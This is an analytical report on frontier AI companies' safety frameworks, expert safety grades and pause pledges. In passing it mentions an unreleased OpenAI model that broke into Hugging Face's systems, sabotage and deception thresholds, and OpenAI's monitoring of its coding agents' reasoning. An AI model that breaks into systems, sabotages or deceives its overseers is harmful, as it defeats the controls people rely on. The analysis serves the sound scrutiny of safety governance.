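Comparisons with rivals can also hide a growing danger. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that companies increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a human expert, an earlier state of the world, the company's last model or a competitor's. They warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the result is a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs without anyone detecting it. For example, if each new model is 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk is more than two and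 a half times as high after 20 releases.

If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it has committed to explaining how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures make its argument easier to challenge, but Anthropic doesn't have to estimate how high the risk would be if it left the industry.

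### What the argument can excuse

Even if the participation argument is sound, it excuses a company only from precautions that would make it uncompetitive. The clearest example is a long unilateral halt to training, which could leave the company too far behind to influence anyone, while its rivals might not slow down at all. Anthropic therefore promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead. Very expensive security is a harder case. A company could argue that the expense and inconvenience would slow it down, but a rival that stole its model would also catch up.

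The argument that a company stays in the race to lower the total risk doesn't obviously excuse it from letting outsiders audit its safety work or from reporting dangerous incidents. An audit takes staff time and exposes some secrets to the auditor, but it needn't delay a release. Reporting an incident lowers the total risk if it helps rivals avoid the same accident.

Giving someone inside the company the authority to stop a release has very little effect on the business until that person uses it. A stop can then do the business a great deal of harm, and a company might reasonably worry about one official halting everything for months while its rivals continue. But it could limit the length of a stop or let the board overrule it. Having nobody with such authority is harder to defend for a company whose leader thinks a release could contribute to a catastrophe.

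Some of Anthropic's promises suggest that competition doesn't rule out these less burdensome precautions. Whatever its rivals do, it has committed to an outside review of its procedures about once a year and to a system for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises a full outside review of a risk report when a model passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and needn't finish before the board sees the report.

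The authority to stop a release is less independent. Anthropic's chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report only when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. These are commitments, so they show only what Anthropic thinks it can promise.

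The same test applies to any other company whose leader takes the risk seriously. HSE's standard requires an operator to take every reasonably practicable precaution, even against a tolerable risk. Under either approach, a company can't easily justify skipping a cheap and useful precaution.

### Objections to the calculation

Many people think p(doom) is too vague to use in calculations. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. The results aren't directly comparable, because the audience had chosen to come and the wording and answer format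 differed, but they show how much the number can depend on who answers and how the question is asked.

This vagueness is a good reason not to take "105 times the limit" literally, but a weaker reason to think that a leader who says 10 percent might be within the limit. Spreading the 10 percent over a century instead of a decade still leaves the yearly risk about ten times too high, and meeting the limit would require spreading it over more than 1,000 years. The vagueness matters more if the leader means a loss of control that kills nobody, because HSE's limits are for deaths and no industrial regulator has a numerical limit for that kind of event.

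Koessler and colleagues also consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They add that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

The benefits of AI also count, since a technology that cured most diseases could save an enormous number of lives. HSE weighs benefits against risks below its upper limit but not normally above it, because it considers some risks too high to impose on people at all. Even without that limit, AI would have to prevent almost every other death during the decade to break even on lives in that period, because the extra risk is 1.05 percent a year and the ordinary death rate is about 1 percent. The balance improves if the benefits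 last for centuries after the danger has passed, but worsens if it includes the future generations that extinction would prevent.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. The people who would bear the risk are also not the ones who choose to take it, and Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

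A company can also reply that its leader fears future models, not its current ones. The yearly figure of 1.05 percent assumes a constant risk. If all the risk falls in the last two years of the decade, it is zero until then and 5.1 percent in each of those two years. A company that is well within HSE's limit today could therefore reach more than 500 times that limit in year nine.

That would be a good reason to continue work on today's models, but a poor reason to delay precautions that take years to prepare, such as security against foreign intelligence services. Aviation regulators also act before a dangerous aircraft can enter service. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer must show before certification that it expects no catastrophic failure in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type.

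## Expert panels that grade company safety practices

Working out which precautions a leader's p(doom) calls for takes many debatable steps. A simpler way to judge a company is to show experts evidence of its safety practices and ask them to grade it. The Future of Life Institute has done this four times since 2024 for its *AI Safety Index*, most recently in July 2026.

### How the index works

The institute's staff began the 2026 edition by choosing 37 indicators, each covering one aspect of a company's conduct. They sorted these into six domains:

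- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and who checks the tests.
- Current Harms (nine) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the quality of the company's published framework, using indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores frameworks itself.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
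- Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers what the company discloses, what its leaders say about extreme risks and where it stands on regulation.

The staff chose the companies mainly by their April 2026 standing on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but they kept the company for one more edition.

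They then gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, including system cards, research papers, interviews and news reports. They also sent each company a survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, graded the evidence. Each covered the domains closest to their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat the lack of a plan for controlling superhuman AI as decisive, and another could give more credit for published research. It did describe what each letter means. In Existential Safety, an A requires a comprehensive strategy "with quantitative safeguards", while a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans.

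The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with an A worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and with a plus adding 0.3 and a minus subtracting 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

Safety Frameworks is about commitments, Risk Assessment is about practice, and part of Information Sharing is about stated beliefs. The overall grade combines them, so it doesn't directly measure any of the three gaps.

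### The 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
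| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, probably because the institute averaged the domain scores before rounding them down to letters. The five grades other than Existential Safety average 2.8, which would be a B-.

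Anthropic's overall grade doesn't reflect how badly it did in Existential Safety, the domain closest to Amodei's fears, because that domain counts for only a sixth of the total. A company with a B in every other domain and an F in this one would average 2.5, enough for second place.

The choice of domains also affects how the companies rank. AI Lab Watch, an older website that Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, evaluates only companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks. The three index domains closest to that subject are Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Averaging only those grades gives Anthropic 2.1, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.6, with Z.ai and Alibaba at 0.2 and the other two at zero. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI nearly disappears, and xAI rises from seventh to fifth. xAI's overall grade is lower partly because people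 used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors, which is a serious harm but not a catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's text doesn't always match its table. OpenAI's grade is a C+ in the text but a C in the table, and the highest grade in Existential Safety is a C- in the text but a D+ in the table. One passage refers to eight companies but names nine. These look like editing slips that don't affect the scores.

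The summary of the reviewers' comments also conflicts with the grading sheet they used. According to the summary, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53, but the sheet lists "No public stance" for OpenAI on that bill. The sheet also describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align the state's rules with federal ones, and a reviewer may have counted this as opposition.

### What the existential safety grades rest on

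The four indicators in this domain are a company's published strategy, its monitoring of models its own staff use, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had a public plan with numerical limits on the chance of losing control. Reviewers saw "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They placed these three ahead of the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers.

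From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic published 46 pieces of safety research relevant to extreme risks, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Meta published nine, Alibaba four and the remaining companies none. For this count, the institute took a list that Stein-Perlman had compiled for AI Lab Watch and added later work and five more companies. The count doesn't measure how good the research is or whether a company uses it on its own models.

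Some reviewers doubted that the research could solve the problem anyway. One criticized the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". That seems a little harsh, since a company that detects deception in a model can decide not to release it, though detection doesn't guarantee that the company will.

A company graded D+ can still take real precautions against losing control of a model. OpenAI, for example, uses one of its strongest models to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company. The monitor reads the agents' full conversations, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that conflict with a user's intent or with security rules. However, this precaution depends on the monitor detecting what the agent is doing.

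The reviewers' standards also help to explain the low grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of an earlier edition, quotes one reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wanted proof that companies could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He described this as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, though the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks are at least 100 times looser. A stricter limit is easy to defend, because losing control of AI could be far worse than a reactor accident. But every company fails a test that demands proof, because none has published a figure to compare with the limit.

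The Risk Assessment category is a more practical test of whether companies' precautions match their leaders' beliefs. One direct way to check Amodei's warning to senators about biological weapons is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt relevant tasks with a model's help and others attempt them without it. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models in its 2026 edition. In December 2025, it had criticized Anthropic for leaving one out of the company's latest round of tests. The leading companies test their models for dangerous knowledge in other ways, but those tests are less direct evidence of what a person could do with the model.

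### Changes since 2024

The first edition covered six companies. Anthropic got a C and the other five got D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on a DeepLearning.AI forum. The second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), reported modest progress by some companies but a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety", especially the risk of losing control. The table shows the grades from the three later editions.

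| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
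| Alibaba | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved. The average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek scored lower.

For 2026 the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Two of the eight reviewers also left and one joined. Small changes in score therefore mean very little, and OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects a difference of only 0.03.

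Even large changes in a company's score may not reflect changes in its conduct. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, then fell by more than half over the next seven months. It had no published safety framework at either point, and it seems unlikely that its practices improved and collapsed that quickly. Part of the swing probably comes from how reviewers treat missing evidence. In 2026, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on DeepSeek's governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

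Survey participation may also have affected the ranking. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. They were the only two companies whose participation changed. Meta answered the survey for the July edition after skipping the previous one, and xAI did the reverse. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, so the survey doesn't fully explain its rise. But xAI's grades fell by a full letter in both Governance and Information Sharing, where a missing survey response is most likely to lower a grade.

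Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- even though the company had retreated from its most demanding promise, its pause pledge. In the same edition, a reviewer complained that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel apparently gave more weight to the new framework's greater detail and its provision for more outside review.

### Stated concern and grades

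The leaders of five of the nine companies have publicly treated extreme risks as serious: Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zhang Peng of Z.ai. The other four leaders have played the risks down, dismissed them or said very little. Grades range from C+ to F in the first group of companies and from D+ to F in the second.

xAI is the clearest case of high concern and poor practice. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", in his lawsuit against Altman. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no strategy for existential safety at xAI, no public plan for monitoring the models its staff use, no technical safety research and no program to support outside researchers. It did publish a risk management framework in 2025, which includes a promise to shut down a system completely if necessary.

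Mistral's overall score is lower than xAI's, but its total gap between stated beliefs and practices is almost certainly smaller, because its CEO, Arthur Mensch, dismisses the danger. Anthropic's leaders express high concern, and the company got the best overall grade, but it got only a D+ in Existential Safety.

xAI shows that a leader's concern doesn't guarantee good grades. The nine cases can't show that concern improves a company's practices, although the top three companies all have leaders from the concerned group. If grades were unrelated to concern, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of that result (5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7).

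Even this modest pattern depends on who counts as concerned. Someone who relied on Altman's cheerful 2025 blog post could move him to the other group, and the top three would no longer fit the pattern. The institute also observes that Meta has put more emphasis on catastrophic risks since a change of leadership in 2025.

The index also builds in some of the link between leaders' statements and company scores, because one indicator rewards companies whose leaders talk about extreme risks. Another records whether leaders endorsed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which the institute organized, and a third records whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, these three would make up 5 percent of the overall score, which is too little to explain the ranking. Dropping the whole Information Sharing domain leaves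 the top four companies in the same order.

### "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior"

Much of the institute's evidence for this finding about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI concerns their positions on AI laws.

Reviewers assessing Google DeepMind contrasted Hassabis's public messages with Google's political conduct. Some of that evidence is indirect, since the grading sheets attribute several of the positions to trade associations that count Google as a member. Hassabis runs the laboratory but doesn't set the parent company's political strategy, so the contrast may reflect a disagreement within the corporation. That distinction matters for judging whether Hassabis means what he says, though outsiders affected by the technology have little reason to care about it.

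For xAI, the sheets list no corporate position on most legislation, so the stronger evidence is the contrast between Musk's warnings and the company's empty record on existential safety. The case against OpenAI is mixed because its positions on state laws have shifted and it endorsed an Illinois safety bill that industry groups opposed.

A company's political positions are weak evidence about its internal practices, because it can test its models carefully and still think a particular bill is badly written. Those positions are better evidence about whether leaders who rely on the participation argument support the binding rules it implies.

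The Future of Life Institute left Anthropic out of this finding, probably because Amodei's public messages are not very reassuring. But the grading sheet on Anthropic describes the clearest example of a growing commitment gap, where, in the institute's words, "leadership conviction and corporate commitment have begun to move in opposite directions". In a 2026 essay, Amodei warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. That February, Anthropic replaced some of its binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry.

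### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026 and says openly that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*.

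The institute says it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the more worried reviewers graded more harshly. Shared pessimism would lower every company's grade, so it is a stronger reason to doubt the top grade, a C+, than to doubt that Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for the ranking. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft because they disclose so little about it, although this protection is among the most important precautions for anyone who believes the risk is catastrophic.

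Z.ai said in its survey response that it has an internal strategy for existential risk, and that it logs all internal use of its models and analyzes the logs for abnormal activity. It still got an F in Existential Safety. If its account is accurate, the grade is too harsh, but reviewers could hardly give full credit for a strategy they hadn't seen.

OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fits with its internal use of new models. It admitted that the testing finished only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks earlier. The other companies didn't describe their practice, which may be the same or worse.

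Comparisons between countries are difficult for a similar reason. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises, partly because they work under binding rules on matters such as content labeling and security assessments. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules to reduce bias, but few of the rules deal with catastrophic risk. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades to the regulations rather than to the companies' initiative.

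Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-source developers. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that its business customers decide how to deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also says it is dangerous to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

This is a reasonable objection to part of the index. Benchmarks test Mistral's models without the controls that a careful customer would add. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have the model. But careless or malicious users can download the same models and add no controls. Open release also doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's grades, because Mistral could publish a full safety framework or answer a survey without closing its models.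 Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high.

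## Safety frameworks: what they commit to and how pause pledges changed

The *AI Safety Index* grades companies on both what they promise and what they do. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the index uses to grade safety frameworks, graded the promises alone in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. That study covers twelve companies, including five that are also in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

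### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers wrote 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted them into four dimensions with equal weight:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company accepts, and which test results call for which safeguards.
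- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, and 50 percent means it covers it fairly well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The table shows the overall scores and those for three subjects directly related to leaders' warnings.

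| Company | Overall | Defining acceptable risk | Policy on halting development | Measures against loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 50% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 30% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 50% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% |
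| Nvidia | 16% | 3% | 25% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 5% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The median overall score is 18 percent. SaferAI also combined the highest score any company got on each criterion, which gave 54 percent. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting promises its competitors have already published.

Keeping those promises might be harder than writing them. Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the study suggests they may face less pressure to carry out what they write. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third.

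No company scored above 22 percent on defining acceptable risk. xAI sets a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept, so outsiders can't compare these figures with the limits for nuclear reactors or aircraft.

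The scores for measures against loss of control are even lower, with a median of 6 percent. Companies mostly describe research they are doing or behavior they want from their models. This may be all they can honestly write, since nobody yet knows which measures would work. But the commitment gap is still large at any company whose leader considers losing control a serious possibility.

### One criterion worked through

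One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has a clear policy of halting development when it can't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic got 50 percent for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. But it made a weaker promise about deployment, to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind got 10 percent, the score for a company that barely acknowledges the subject.

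This criterion is worth 3.25 percent of the overall score, because it counts for 20 percent of its group, the group for 65 percent of its dimension, and the dimension for 25 percent of the total. Anthropic scored 50 percent on it, which added about 1.6 points to its total, and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent, which added about 0.3. A company that scored 50 percent could drop its pause pledge, perhaps the most expensive promise in the document, and lose less than two points.

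The scores also depend on judgment. xAI got the same 50 percent as Anthropic, though it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The study includes the reasoning behind each score.

### Why the study grades text

In 2024, SaferAI's ratings also counted system cards and research papers. SaferAI stopped counting them because they may show only what a company did once, and because including them favors companies that publish a lot. The scores therefore help measure the commitment gap but not the compliance gap.

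SaferAI revised the study in 2026, after Anthropic replaced its policy. The revision mentions the new policy but still scores version 2.2, from May 2025. The highest score in the study therefore belongs to a framework that Anthropic no longer uses.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which set out the safeguards needed as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

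Anthropic's pause pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That is a much more ordinary situation, and it made the whole pledge conditional on what competitors did. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

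Anthropic lists its other changes in a log at the end of the policy. Several of them reduced what it had to do:

- In October 2024, it extended one interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of improving the tests.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
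- In May 2025, it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. It released its first model under that standard the same month.

It also added thresholds during this period, including one for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework on February 24, 2026, and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. It also stopped promising very strong security for future models and now only recommends this to the industry as a whole. Williams and Freund point out that the new version didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

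Version 3.0 also removed a threshold for automating AI research. Under it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic kept only a more distant threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and revised the definition again in April and July.

Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also covers a doubling in the rate of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to even faster progress. If developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic says the threshold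 has "proven difficult to operationalize", which is a good reason to revise it, but each revision also lets the company change when its strictest promises apply.

In place of the pause pledge, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its staff use. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report.

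### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

The new policy includes a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It has a row for each of four capability thresholds, summarized here:

| A model that could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current safeguards or better ones, including filters on dangerous answers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
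| Replace the rare experts needed to make new chemical or biological weapons | Apply at least its current safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Make a similar argument that covers well-funded teams, probably with security that could withstand attacks by states |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behavior, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit such sabotage |
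| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical AI development, test its models' alignment and have outsiders review its risk reports | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states, malicious insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The difference between the last two columns is close to a published measure of Anthropic's commitment gap. The middle column lists what the company is prepared to plan for regardless of its competitors, and the right-hand column lists what it believes would keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" if the whole industry did it.

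The gap is small for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it does not guarantee this. It says much the same about sabotage. The gap is largest for automated AI research, where Anthropic recommends controls that would probably have to restrain even a company's chief executive. It also recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic does not promise to adopt either measure itself. It expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks, but it could do so and still fall far short of its own recommendations.

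One weakness of this measure is that Anthropic wrote both columns and could close the gap by recommending less. Most recommendations also call for a "strong argument". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one, and would prefer outside bodies to decide.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has moved some of its former pledge into an appendix of competitor-contingent commitments, which bind it only if its rivals are in a particular position. They cover three situations:

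- If Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary until it does.
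- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay in this case.

These promises don't require Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. In such a race Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Yet Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and says the situation "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". The company also writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but under SaferAI's method, wording like that would score lower than a firm promise.

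The appendix could still be useful if other companies adopted similar promises. Suppose three developers each promise to delay a dangerous model as long as the other two do the same. They all keep their promises whether all three delay or none does. The outcome depends on whether each developer can tell what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of its scenarios applies. Without better ways to check on rivals, the promises will rarely bind anyone.

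### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it replaced this with two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It would now consider releasing a model that reached the High threshold if suitable safeguards were in place.

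This change weakened the framework less than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new thresholds describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. Some of the other changes weakened it more clearly. OpenAI removed the risk of models manipulating people from the framework and now handles it through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. In its study, SaferAI also notes that the first version included a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk, and says it found no comparable commitment in the second.

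In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. Taken literally, the pledge means development could resume as soon as OpenAI wrote down what the safeguards should be. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI sets a stricter condition, requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

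Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may do so only if overall risk doesn't increase. Fortune reported that this could include releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The condition on overall risk makes the clause narrower than a right to copy competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition and has an obvious interest in finding that it has.

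OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says its leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for having the advisory group and 90 percent for the board committee, but the group can't stop a release by itself.

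In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training and needed an approach beyond its current framework. The revised framework is meant to combine safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the existing framework dates to 2023.

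On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI was handling the model under a framework it had already said didn't go far enough.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and SaferAI found that several promises in each had become weaker or vaguer. Google DeepMind presented its new version, 3.0, from September 2025, as stronger. Google DeepMind was also the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four kinds of danger on SaferAI's list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

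| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Updating the safety argument for a released model | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for automating AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates" |
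| Google DeepMind | Comparison with competitors | Not mentioned | A small added risk compared with competitors can help justify deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Internal oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | Promised | No longer promised |
| xAI | Reporting to law enforcement | Immediately | "We may notify" |

xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its February 2025 draft. By the time it published the final version that August, it had already released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A draft isn't a commitment, so xAI broke no promise by releasing the model. But the final framework no longer contained the thresholds that Grok 4 would have crossed.

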